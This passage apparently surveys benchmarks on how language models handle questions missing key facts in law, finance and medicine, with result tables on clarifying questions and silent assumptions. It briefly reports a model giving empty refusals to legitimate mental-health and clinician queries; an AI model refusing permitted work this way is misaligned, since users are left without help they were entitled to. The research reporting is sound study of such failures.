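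Huang thought the agreement was invalid because the factory had applied pressure. An appeal court disagreed that it was invalid but revoked it as grossly unfair, partly because Huang had signed without knowing about the employer's application for recognition. A lawyer has to ask who applied and when to find the unfairness argument. The lawyer also has to ask whether the one-year period for revoking the agreement has expired and whether Huang has already been to arbitration. One model, Olmo-3-32B-Think, accepted Huang's theory, missed the sequence of dates, and misquoted a figure of 4,000 yuan in the settlement as 40,000.

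The benchmark contains 461 cases like this, 264 from Chinese law and 197 from US law. In each, a model interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and then writes a memo. The client answers from what the person believed, while the judges also see what the court found. Legal experts listed the questions a lawyer should ask and the issues the memo should resolve. Four scores separate the stages, where 1 is the maximum:

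| Model | Facts mentioned in the memo | Listed questions asked | Facts used correctly | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.360 | 0.504 | 0.331 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.420 | 0.268 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.441 | 0.257 |

GLM-5.1's memos mentioned 77% of the facts, but the model asked only 36% of the listed questions. The client must have volunteered many of those facts or revealed them in reply to other questions. A test that checked only the memo would give the model credit for facts it hadn't asked about.

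A model that asks good questions doesn't always use the answers well either. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro asked more of the listed questions than Claude Opus 4.7 but resolved fewer of the issues. Across all 26 models, however, the average of the first two scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the average of the last two. These results suggest that the three abilities are distinct but related, although a few very weak models probably raise the correlation.

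A model can ask about a missing fact in the interview and still assume it in the memo. In one conversation about a dispute over an online report and a photo, Kimi-K2.6 rightly asked whether the photo identified anyone and where the report came from. The client gave short, evasive answers. The memo then treated the report as fabricated and the photo as identifying someone, although the client had confirmed neither. Such a silent assumption is harder to spot than one in a first reply because the memo follows what looks like a careful interview.

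### Why the percentages don't share a scale

The three tests each produce a figure for how well models notice gaps, but the figures count different things:

| Test | Material | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| *InsufficiencyBench* | One US legal question | Missing elements that the model identifies |
| First study in *LexPilot* | One message about a Chinese case | Replies that explicitly mention a gap |
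| *DLawBench* | An interview of up to ten turns | Listed questions that the model asks |

Suppose Huang's first message leaves out four facts, and a model says only that it needs to know when Huang signed the agreement. It has found one of the four missing facts, so its recall is 0.25. The second measure counts the reply as a full success because it explicitly mentions a gap. If the experts listed seven questions, close to the average in *DLawBench*, the model has asked one of them and scores 0.14.

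GPT-5.4's results varied widely with the setting. It explicitly mentioned the gap in 7.3% of its replies in the *LexPilot* study, but asked 54% of the listed questions in *DLawBench*. The *LexPilot* study gives the model a message that ends by asking whether the claim will succeed. *DLawBench* requires it to choose at each turn between questioning the client and submitting the memo, so asking is part of the task. Neither figure is GPT-5.4's general rate of noticing missing facts.

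A model's ranking in one test doesn't always hold in another either. LegalOne-8B did fairly well on the first task in *LexPilot*, yet finished last of 26 in *DLawBench*, where it asked fewer than 10% of the listed questions. Recognising that something is missing from a short text may be much easier than conducting an interview. Comparing models within one test is safer, as is comparing broad patterns across tests, such as the difficulty of handling both complete and incomplete questions well.

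### What can someone without a lawyer supply?

Many people with legal problems have nobody to sort the facts for them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites research finding that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. Chief judges and clerks surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, reported that filings by people without lawyers often left out material facts or buried them in a long story. A test that gives a model facts already selected and ordered by a lawyer therefore shows the best the model can do.

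Most users know when they signed something, whose name is on the contract and how much they paid, or can look it up in their papers. The last letter from the court often shows what stage a case has reached. The models' difficulty with amounts looks avoidable, because the user can often check the amount on a receipt or bank statement.

Users' answers may also be wrong. In *DLawBench*, the court record corrected, narrowed or rejected the client's understanding of 69% of the facts. The share is probably lower for everyday questions, because cases that lead to published judgments are unusually contentious. Even so, asking Huang for dates gives a system something to test against the law, whereas asking whether the agreement is valid gets Huang's theory.

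Real people may also hesitate or correct themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing how the simulated user responded to the first relevant question. One version gave a vague answer and supplied the fact only if the model followed up. The other gave an incomplete or mistaken answer and corrected it in the next turn. The scores for predicting the verdict were:

| Model | No questions | Cooperative user | Hesitant user | Self-correcting user |
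|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.447 | 0.435 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.402 | 0.388 |

Zhang and colleagues describe these declines as limited. They are small relative to the whole score but large relative to the benefit of asking questions. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.087 from questioning a cooperative user but only about 0.02 from questioning one who made a mistake and corrected it, and that smaller gain could be partly chance.

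*DLawBench* also varied how its simulated clients behaved. Models did almost as well with clients who challenged them as with cooperative ones, perhaps because a client who argues still reveals what they think happened. Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or said little.

Longer consultations might help with reluctant clients. Those in *LeCoDe* average about 30 turns. Even if only half are the client's, that is more than the ten *DLawBench* allows and far more than the three rounds of questions in *LexPilot*.

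## What happens when a financial question leaves out the horizon, the product or the investor?

A stylised calculation shows how much the horizon can matter to someone who asks, "Should I put my savings into shares?" Suppose that yearly log returns on shares are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 16%. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. A log return is the natural logarithm of the final value divided by the starting value, so the log returns of successive years add up. Over *T* years, the total has a mean of 0.05*T* and a standard deviation of 0.16√*T*. The chance of ending with less than the starting sum is then

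P(loss) = Φ(−0.05T / (0.16√T)) = Φ(−0.3125√T)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Horizon | Chance of a loss | One investor in 100 loses at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38% | 28% |
| 18 months | 35% | 32% |
| 10 years | 16% | 49% |
| 20 years | 8% | 49% |
| 30 years | 4% | 42% |

A loss on shares becomes much less likely over time, but the worst outcomes are more severe after twenty years than after one. Even in this simple model, it would be wrong to tell someone that shares are safe if they wait long enough.

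A test built on this calculation should accept a reply that asks when the person needs the money, states the period it assumes ("for money you won't touch for at least ten years"), or gives different advice for short and long periods. It shouldn't require the percentages in the table or a fixed minimum number of years for holding shares, because good advisers disagree about that. A warning that "share prices can go down as well as up" isn't enough, because it applies to every horizon. In the complete version, the person might need the whole sum for a house deposit in eighteen months. Asking about the horizon would then be over-hedging, and recommending mostly shares would be a different failure, because the model was given the horizon and didn't use it.

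The calculation leaves out fees, tax and inflation, and crashes happen more often than its normal distribution implies. It also treats the average return as known. If the true average is 3%, the chance of a loss after one year rises from 38% to 43%, but the chance after twenty years rises from 8% to 20%. The reassuring long-term figure therefore depends more on a guess about the average return. The calculation also assumes that the investor pays in once and holds for the full period, but someone who plans to invest for twenty years may lose their job in the third and have to sell.

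### Having the horizon and using it

Rules for human advisers treat how long a customer plans to invest and whether they might need cash as separate facts. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, requires a firm under its rule *2111. Suitability* to use reasonable diligence to learn a customer's investment profile before recommending anything. The profile includes time horizon and liquidity needs, along with age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience and risk tolerance. FINRA says the previous version of the rule didn't explicitly list time horizon. Rule 2111 doesn't cover everything US brokers must do, because recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, a separate federal rule, are exempt from it. A test writer could still use the list as a checklist, writing a saver's profile with every item and then deleting one at a time.

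No published test seems to leave the time horizon out of a financial question and check whether the model says that its advice depends on it. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) comes fairly close. It gives models a seven-question investor questionnaire in which two questions concern the horizon. The answers can show what kind of investor a model describes by default, but not whether its advice would mention that assumption. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares advice based on prompts that people wrote themselves with advice based on a fuller, standardised prompt. This is similar to comparing incomplete and complete versions of a question, but the fuller prompt adds many facts at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the horizon.

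Other studies supply the horizon and check how much it affects the advice. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked for a portfolio chosen from 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted each recommendation from the facts in the profile, and calculated each fact's share *s* of the predictive weight. Their measure of concentration is

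FC = Σ sⱼ²

which is 1 if a single fact explains everything and much lower if many facts contribute. For GPT-4o's recommendations on shares, it was 0.78. Across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance had 57 to 88% of the weight, and the horizon and age had much less. GPT-5.4 itself used the facts more evenly.

The profiles varied each fact independently, so some clients called themselves aggressive investors but needed the money soon. A good adviser would let the horizon override the stated attitude in those cases. But the weights also depend on how widely each fact varies in the profiles, so they don't show exactly how much a model would change its advice for a particular client.

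In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) described 100 American households to language models eleven times each, changing only the answer to a question about willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any household, whatever its age, wealth or horizon.

This is more of a problem because people's answers are unstable. In a US survey of 3,712 households, 41% chose a different one of four risk levels two years later. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these households, once with each answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended proportion in shares moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when an identical prompt was repeated. Some households may have genuinely changed their attitude to risk, since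 the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, but answers also changed a lot in a laboratory retest six months apart, with no crisis in between.

In a scripted follow-up, asking one clarifying question reduced the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer. Asking about a fact the user has already stated would normally count as over-hedging, but it can be good advice when the fact is as unreliable as this one, so a test writer should not automatically penalise it.

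Asking for the missing details also helps only if the model understands the reply. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) tested how well LLM advisers identified investors' preferences in conversation. They were right about 80% of the time for growth-oriented and conservative investors, similar to a human expert, but did substantially worse for risk-takers. Investors caused some of the mistakes, and the model caused others by attributing preferences to them that they had not expressed.

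### One fund, several correct returns

A question about a named product can look complete and still have several correct answers. Yadav and colleagues give the example "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" This Indian mutual fund comes in two plans that hold the same investments. Investors buy the Direct plan without a distributor, while the Regular plan has higher fees because they include the distributor's commission. Over the same three years, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%. An investor who put in one million rupees would have ended up with about 29,300 rupees more in the Direct plan.

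The payout option, the period and the timing of payments also affect the figure:

| What the investor holds | Period | Return a year |
|---|---|---|
| Direct plan, one payment | 3 years | 14.72% |
| Regular plan, one payment | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Regular plan with regular payouts | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, 5,000 rupees a month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct plan, one payment | 5 years | 15.67% |

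The investor who takes payouts has the highest three-year return in the table, 15.12%. But for every 100 rupees invested, that investor receives 144.1 rupees in total, while one who leaves the gains in the same plan receives 147.9. The percentage takes into account that some of the money came back early. A reply that gave 15.12% as the best three-year result would therefore mislead someone who wanted the largest final sum.

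Yadav and colleagues list fourteen things a financial question can leave open:

| Group | What may be missing |
|---|---|
| The subject | The fund or company; the plan and payout option; the unit and scale |
| The measurement | The measure itself; the horizon and as-of date; one payment or several; before or after costs and tax |
| The standard of judgement | The comparison; the investor's objective; the measure of risk |
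| The setting | Jurisdiction; tax status; market conditions; the date of the data and rules |

The list comes from regulations and professional practice, not from users' questions, so it doesn't show which of its fourteen items people most often leave out. It also can't settle whether a particular omission matters. In the part of the work that covers plans, a return counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference figure, or within half a percentage point if that is larger. For the Direct plan's return of 14.72%, the tolerance is 0.74 points. The Regular plan's return is 0.75 points lower, just outside the tolerance, so with a slightly looser one the choice of plan would no longer count as material for this fund.

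### A figure with the wrong label

The gap can also be in the data a system retrieves. In the first of their three studies, Yadav and colleagues asked 22 questions in precise and vague wordings. For some of the answers, a lookup tool returned one record whose label didn't make clear what the figure measured. For others, it returned every candidate figure with a full label.

One question was how much new money had gone into a category of funds. The tool returned about 850 billion rupees, labelled "growth". GPT-4.1 reported this as the net inflow, but it was the change in the funds' total assets, which also includes the effect of market price movements. The real inflow was about 293 billion rupees.

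On 14 questions where the ambiguous record lacked the requested figure, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B gave 96 wrong answers out of 126. With fully labelled records, they gave 7 wrong answers out of 126. The labelled records also contained the requested figure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling. With the ambiguous record, a good reply had to point out the problem or ask about it, and the models almost never asked.

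The errors could reverse a conclusion. One question was whether large-company funds had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. All nine replies based on an ambiguous record said yes, because the funds had returned 8.2% and the record gave 7.6% for the index. The 7.6% excluded dividends. With dividends included, the index had returned 8.9%, more than the funds. Since 2018, India's regulator has required funds to use the version of the index that includes dividends.

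Clearer field names helped some models, but not always. When Yadav and colleagues renamed the fields for three small models, the number of answers that attached the user's label to the wrong figure fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 where the record described a different company, fund or method. The number fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72 where the record contained a measure closely related to the one requested, such as the change in assets instead of the inflow. The user's wording seems to have influenced the answers more than the field names did. This part of the experiment was small, and Yadav and colleagues regard its overall result as suggestive.

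Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 99 of 126 answers based on ambiguous records. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 and mostly pointed out the gap or asked about it. These counts are probably somewhat high, because a language model coded the answers under stricter rules than the paper's definition of the error. A person with finance training checked 50 answers and agreed closely with the model's coding of which were wrong, with a kappa of 0.90. LLM judges accepted many of the wrong answers. Prompting one model to check its data against the question reduced errors, mainly by making it ask for clarification more often.

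### The first column wins

In Study 2, eleven current models received real records for ten funds. Some questions omitted the plan, and others did not specify whether the investor had paid in once or every month. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered every question correctly when these details were included, so if either model failed when they were missing, it would not be because it couldn't find the figure.

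Two language models read each answer, and the main results cover only the answers on which they agreed. Of the 713 such answers that gave a figure in response to an open question, 149 (21%) did not mention the missing choice. Five models produced 140 of these. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always named the choice in the agreed answers. If every disagreement between the readers counted as a failure, their failure rates would rise to as much as 10% and 30%, respectively, when they fetched the data with tools. These two models were also the readers, so their results call for some caution.

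In all 81 answers that made a silent assumption about payments and on which the readers agreed, the model assumed a single payment. But the investor had written "I have been investing" since 2021, which could well describe monthly payments. For HDFC Flexi Cap Fund, the five-year returns on a single payment and on monthly payments differ by about two percentage points.

Even when an answer gave both plans, the order of the columns in the data influenced which plan the user saw first. The plan in the first column came first in 130 of 145 answers, and swapping the columns changed the leading plan in 61 of 84 matched pairs. The figures for both plans were correct and labelled, so this is a much milder fault than a silent assumption, but it could still mislead an investor who stops reading after the first number. One model, Grok 4.7, also called the Regular plan "the standard plan" in eight of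 ten answers when it came first, and never when it came second.

When the system has the user's records, a sensible remedy would be to put the user's plan first. When it doesn't, a test can swap the order of the cases between runs to check whether the system treats them equally. This check would also suit answers that depend on whether the horizon is short or long.

### A missing investor becomes a resident

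Study 3 involved facts about the investor, which a model could look up with tools. It used two cases in which someone sells fund units worth several hundred thousand rupees:

| Investor | Correct answer | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lives outside India; has a gain of 52,835 rupees on a debt fund | Receives 536,350 rupees | 552,835 rupees if the model treats the investor as a resident |
| Lives in India; has a gain of 266,118 rupees on a share fund and 60,000 rupees of other gains that year | Owes 26,145 rupees in tax | 18,345 rupees if the model overlooks the other gains; 23,516 rupees under the old rule |

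In the first case, the fund has to withhold 30% of a non-resident's gain plus a levy of 4% of that tax. In the second, the other gains use up 60,000 rupees of the 125,000-rupee allowance, leaving 65,000. The tax is therefore

0.125 × (266,118 − 65,000) × 1.04 = 26,145 rupees

Under the rule that applied until July 2024, only 40,000 rupees of the allowance would be left and the rate would be lower, so the tax would be

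0.10 × (266,118 − 40,000) × 1.04 = 23,516 rupees

The outdated answer is about 10% too low. Its facts about the investor and its arithmetic are correct, so a user would have little reason to suspect that the rule is out of date.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, whose training data ended before the 2024 tax change, used the old rule. Adding the current rule to the prompt corrected GPT-4.1's answer in all five runs, while adding the investor's facts without the rule corrected it in none. When a tool calculated the tax under the old rule, GPT-4.1 passed on the result in all five runs. A newer model's training data may include the 2024 change, but the model will have the same problem the next time the law changes unless it checks a dated source.

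When the country of residence was deleted from the investor's profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the country was missing. When a form required an entry for residence, the model filled in "resident", so making a field compulsory doesn't ensure that the value comes from the investor.

When the profile contained the fact, a required field or a checklist made Gemini 3.1 Pro look it up in 10 of 10 runs, while a mention in a tool's description did so in only 1 of 10. Answers could still be wrong after the fact was found. In one set of runs, the model found that the investor lived abroad 15 times out of 15, but 14 times it repeated a resident's figure from a calculator that couldn't take residence as an input. With a checklist, GPT-4.1 retrieved the required facts in 10 of 10 runs but got every answer wrong. It could state the 30% rule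 for non-residents when asked directly, but did not apply it to the sale.

Yadav and colleagues chose these two models because both had failed in earlier trials, so their failure rates don't represent models in general. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the facts without prompting and were right in all 20 of their combined runs. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16% and covers only two cases. None of the three studies measured how often real investors leave out these facts, so they can't show how common the errors are in practice. Study 3 scored only the figure, so a reply that gave the wrong figure but clearly stated its assumption would have counted the same as one that left it unstated.

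*InvestorNerd* (2026) describes another system, which produces financial plans from a questionnaire with broad ranges for income and spending. The system stated in its report that it had used the midpoints, $225,000 for income and $175,000 for spending, to illustrate a yearly surplus of about $50,000, and it instructed the user to calculate the actual surplus. If both ranges were $50,000 wide, the surplus could be anything from zero to $100,000. Giving those limits too would show the user how much the surplus depends on the midpoint assumption.

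### Finding the figure the user means

Two other benchmarks leave out different kinds of information. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) ask for a figure from a company's accounts without saying which version the user wants. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) remove a premise from exam questions.

| Test | Missing element | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, Study 1 | What a retrieved figure measures | The database's documentation |
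| Yadav and colleagues, Study 2 | The plan or pattern of payments | The user or their account |
| Yadav and colleagues, Study 3 | Residence, other gains or the current tax rule | The investor's records or a dated legal source |
| Wang and colleagues | Which version of a company's figure the user means | A simulated user |
| Dai and colleagues | A premise needed to solve an exam problem | Nobody during the test |

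Neither new benchmark tests how models respond when a saver's request leaves out the time horizon. The seven questions about time in FinInteract concern which financial year or quarter a figure covers. Dai and colleagues remove premises about time, among other kinds, but only from exam problems.

FinInteract has 173 questions, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese. Each has two correct answers, a "default" reading and an "intended" one, and a hidden note says which one counts. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the part that runs its apps. The model can read a passage containing both figures and put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user who has the note. The percentages of answers that matched the intended reading were:

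| Model | Passage only | Passage and questions | Meaning supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 4.6 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.8 | 28.9 | 91.9 |

The last column, which works like a set of complete questions, shows that the models can usually find the right number once they know what is meant. The middle column shows that models that can ask what is meant don't always find out and use the answer. GPT-4o asked in 99% of cases, but most of its errors were further requests for details after the simulated user had already replied. GPT-5's questions usually touched on the right kind of ambiguity, but its first question focused on it only 6% of the time.

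The low scores partly reflect how Wang and colleagues selected the questions. They rejected any question for which a model reached the intended reading at least twice in ten attempts without the note, so the remaining questions have intended readings that models rarely guess. Two people with finance training, who could ask one yes-or-no question each time, reached the intended reading on 30% of a sample of 50. Someone who recognised the two candidate figures in the passage and picked one at random would be right about half the time. Neither the people nor any of the 16 models reached that level, with or without asking questions, so something must have led them towards the other reading.

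GPT-4o's passage-only answers matched the default reading 37.0% of the time, about three times as often as the intended one. An ordinary benchmark that treated the default reading as correct would therefore have given GPT-4o a score of 37%. However, the default is sometimes odd. In the Meta example, the default is the figure for the apps business, although many people would take a company's operating income to mean the company's total.

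The main score compares a single final answer with the intended reading. It isn't designed to reward a reply that gives both Meta's total and the figure for its apps business, each clearly labeled. Yadav and colleagues would consider that a good response, and it would serve users who wanted either figure without a follow-up question.

### Exam questions with no supported answer

RealFin contains 1,178 complete questions in the style of professional exams and 842 with missing premises. A missing premise can be an economic assumption, a valuation method, a contractual limit or the accounting standard to apply. Dai and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice versions in English and Chinese.

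One of the incomplete questions asks how far a bond's yield will fall but leaves out the figure. The options are 10, 20, 25 and 30 hundredths of a percentage point. Nothing in the question supports any of them, but the answer key still lists the original figure of 25. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25, gave its confidence as 85 out of 100, and was marked correct.

A high score on these incomplete questions doesn't show that a model detected the missing information because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, a model can gain marks when its unstated assumption happens to match the old answer. GPT-5.1-mini scored 80.6% on the complete English questions and 89.0% on the incomplete ones, while in Chinese its score fell from 80.8% to 68.5%. Some of the incomplete questions also seem answerable. One is about the level at which a partnership with pass-through taxation pays tax, and the answer, the individual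 partner, appears to need no further facts.

Dai and colleagues then replaced the keyed answer with "none of the above". GPT-5.1-mini's score fell to 68.2% in English and 30.6% in Chinese. The five general-purpose models averaged 65.5% and 39.6%. These drops suggest many of the earlier marks came from guesses, but the new format has a similar weakness. A model that silently assumes 25 may choose "none of the above" just because 25 is no longer on the list.

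The models' explanations help to separate the two. GPT-OSS-120B chose "none of the above" on 89.1% of the English questions, but its explanation identified the missing premise on only 20.7%. Fin-R1, a small model trained for financial reasoning, chose that option slightly less often, on 84.5%, but identified the missing premise on 42.5%. The 89.1% figure needs checking. GPT-OSS-120B and two other models have scores that are identical to two decimal places before and after the change of options in both languages, which would be unlikely if the correct option had changed.

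A better test would include an option such as "the size of the fall in yield is missing", alongside options naming facts the question does supply. A model that assumed 25 without saying so could no longer get the mark just because 25 wasn't on the list.

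## What happens when a medical question leaves out facts about the patient?

Someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a bad back may not mention, or even know, that they have kidney disease. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, gives models marks for asking about such facts, among many other things. It contains 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for a good reply to each one, and an LLM judge checks a model's reply against them. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *HealthBench-Psych* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all use it in reports on their models, so its scoring affects what these companies count as good medical advice.

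### What HealthBench rewards

National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes, of which two concern missing facts. Context-seeking tests whether a model notices that it lacks a fact and asks for it. Responding under uncertainty tests whether it hedges when nothing supports a firm answer. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if the reply would mislead the user. The score for a conversation is

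(points for criteria met − penalties) / (all positive points available)

An invented set of criteria for the ibuprofen question shows what this can hide:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that kidney disease or late pregnancy would change the answer | +8 |
| Recommends the lowest dose that works, for a few days | +6 |
| Explains which symptoms need urgent care | +6 |
| States that ibuprofen is safe for everyone | −8 |

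A reply that only asks about kidney disease and pregnancy gets 8 of the 20 points, or 0.40. A reply that gives sound advice on the dose and the urgent symptoms, but doesn't mention kidneys or pregnancy, gets 0.60 even though it silently assumes that neither is a concern. A model's total score therefore doesn't show how it handles missing facts. Its score on the context-seeking theme would show more, and companies can calculate that from results they already have.

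Flathers and colleagues used the same approach to isolate one medical specialty, testing 20 models on the 610 conversations about mental health. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were statistically tied at the top, with scores from 0.610 to 0.627. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 0.176. Kimi K3 scored 0.568, clearly below the older Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal in 10 conversations, mostly about psychiatric medicines or from clinicians asking about a patient's care. Users can't learn from an empty reply what information is missing, and Claude Opus 5 scored roughly zero or less on these conversations.

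HealthBench Professional, a successor from 2026, uses clinicians' real chats instead of invented conversations. In July 2026, LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first among the three models it tracks, with a score of 60.5, and warned that Anthropic's scores are not comparable. The test adjusts scores for length, presumably because a long reply can meet more criteria just by including more information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives revised HealthBench values for that model because OpenAI found that it had misconfigured the original evaluations.

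### When half the message is gone

The 50 HealthBench conversations that Afrasyab cut short test this more directly. A reply failed if it gave a confident, definite answer as though nothing were missing. The first column of results below uses only judges from companies other than the model's own. The other two come from 100 MedQA exam questions, first without the description of the case and then intact:

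| Model | Overconfident replies to half a message | Chose a medical answer with the case removed | Correct with the case intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 20% | 92% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21% | 10% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 17% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 15% | 96% |

Afrasyab concludes that the models' problem is judging when they know enough, not a lack of medical knowledge. The last column supports this, although exam questions and patients' messages call for somewhat different knowledge. The middle column probably overstates the models' ability, because the instructions hinted that facts were missing.

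The ranking of the models depends on the format, so a multiple-choice test can't replace one with free replies. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most cautious in conversation but the least cautious on the exam. In a larger run with 300 exam questions, it chose a medical answer 22% of the time when the case was missing, against 9% for Grok 4.3. A gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance, although Afrasyab describes the results of the three larger models as overlapping. One possible explanation for the change in ranking is that a model could be good at asking a user for more information but still tend to choose a plausible answer from a list.

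Fifty conversations are too few to give exact rates. When Afrasyab repeatedly resampled them, Claude Opus 4.8 always came out best, and Gemini 3.5 Flash came out worst in 87% of the samples. Under a slightly stricter rule for counting failures, Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 7% of the clinical messages that really lacked a needed fact, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 each failed on 21%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed on 32%. The true rates may be higher, since doctors accepted fewer of the replies than the automated judges did.

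The failures also clustered on certain messages. Twenty-six of the 50 messages produced no failures, and three produced failures from all four models. Adding more messages like those 26 would raise every model's score, even though the models would be no safer.

### Deciding, asking or handing over

A doctor who lacks a fact can ask the patient or refer the case to a colleague, but a test that records only whether a model withheld an answer doesn't distinguish between the two. MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to test question-asking by letting a model request more information about a patient before choosing a diagnosis. Just telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

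Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, cite that result and add the third choice. They took 50 invented patients from DDXPlus, a public set of diagnostic cases, and showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts in each patient's record, for a total of 200 situations. The model could diagnose, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician. They didn't tell the model how much of the record was hidden. If it chose to ask, it then saw a list of the hidden questions, picked one, got the answer from the record, and had to diagnose or defer.

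The three models had identical facts, but at least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked a question in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the facts and in 50% when it had all of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the facts. With all the facts, Gemini asked a question in 6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 2%.

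Qwen's late questions are not necessarily all over-hedging. It asks them when the record has no more facts to add, but a complete record can still fit several diseases, and a real doctor might order another test. Yang and Wu had the correct diagnosis for each patient but no label for the correct action, so the study shows how the models differ but not which of them is right.

They did check whether Qwen's questions helped. In 105 situations they compared the fact it had asked for with one drawn at random from the same hidden list:

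| | Fact Qwen chose | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis afterwards | 68% | 57% |
| Gave the correct diagnosis | 44% | 38% |
| Correct, among the diagnoses given | 65% | 67% |

Choosing its own question seems to have made Qwen more likely to commit to a diagnosis, but the diagnoses it gave were no more accurate. With so few cases, even the difference in the first row could be due to chance. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a question by how confident the model is after receiving the answer.

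Having more choices didn't clearly make Qwen safer either. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it gave 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses in the 200 situations. With all three choices, correct diagnoses fell to 78, while wrong ones fell only to 30. Many patients whom Qwen would have diagnosed correctly got a referral or an unanswered question instead. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does and how long patients wait for a clinician.

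### Three ways to handle an incomplete report

PSEBench, the test based on Minnesota's rules for reporting hospital incidents, has far more incomplete cases. Its task is to decide whether an incident is reportable, not to advise a patient, but it does record which fact is missing from each of its 1,362 incomplete reports. That lets Han and colleagues separate models that ask from models that ask about the right thing:

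| Model | Incomplete reports with no question asked | Match between questions and missing facts (F1) | Correct final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 77% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 78% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 25% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 72% | 68% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 99% | 57% | 42% |

Gemini's and Claude's responses usually included questions, mostly about the missing facts. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model with extra medical training, almost never produced any. Llama produced questions nearly as often as Claude, but they were largely about other things, and it reached almost as few correct verdicts as HuatuoGPT-o1. GPT-OSS-120B rarely produced questions, but those it did produce were good, so it seems able to identify what matters in a report and to lack only a routine check for missing facts.

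The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often these models asked questions when no facts were missing. Han and colleagues give Gemini 3.1 Pro an F1 of 88% and Llama 3.1 8B an F1 of 47% for telling incomplete reports from complete ones. If that score covers all 5,074 reports in the benchmark, Llama also asked questions about roughly 70% of the complete reports, and Gemini about 5 or 6%. The paired score is then about 0.85 for Gemini and less than 0.2 for Llama. A test with only incomplete reports would have put the two models within five percentage points of each other.

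Two other medical models, MedGemma and a smaller version of HuatuoGPT-o1, answered without mentioning the missing facts even more often than the one in the table. Han and colleagues suspect that medical training rewards confident answers in a single turn. This is plausible because much medical training material comes from exams, but they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked the medical training.

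### Asking well and still failing the task

The models in PSEBench question a program that holds the facts, whereas those in *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) question a simulated patient, who may not volunteer what matters. Thirty-five clinicians wrote the 333 cases, each with a hidden list of topics a doctor must raise and tests, orders or other steps a doctor must carry out. A typical case has four topics and five steps. The model has 32 turns to question the patient, use its tools and record a diagnosis. It gets credit for a topic only if it asks about it, even when the patient mentions the topic unprompted.

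These are the results for four of the 31 models:

| Model | Required topics raised | Correct diagnosis | All required steps done | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
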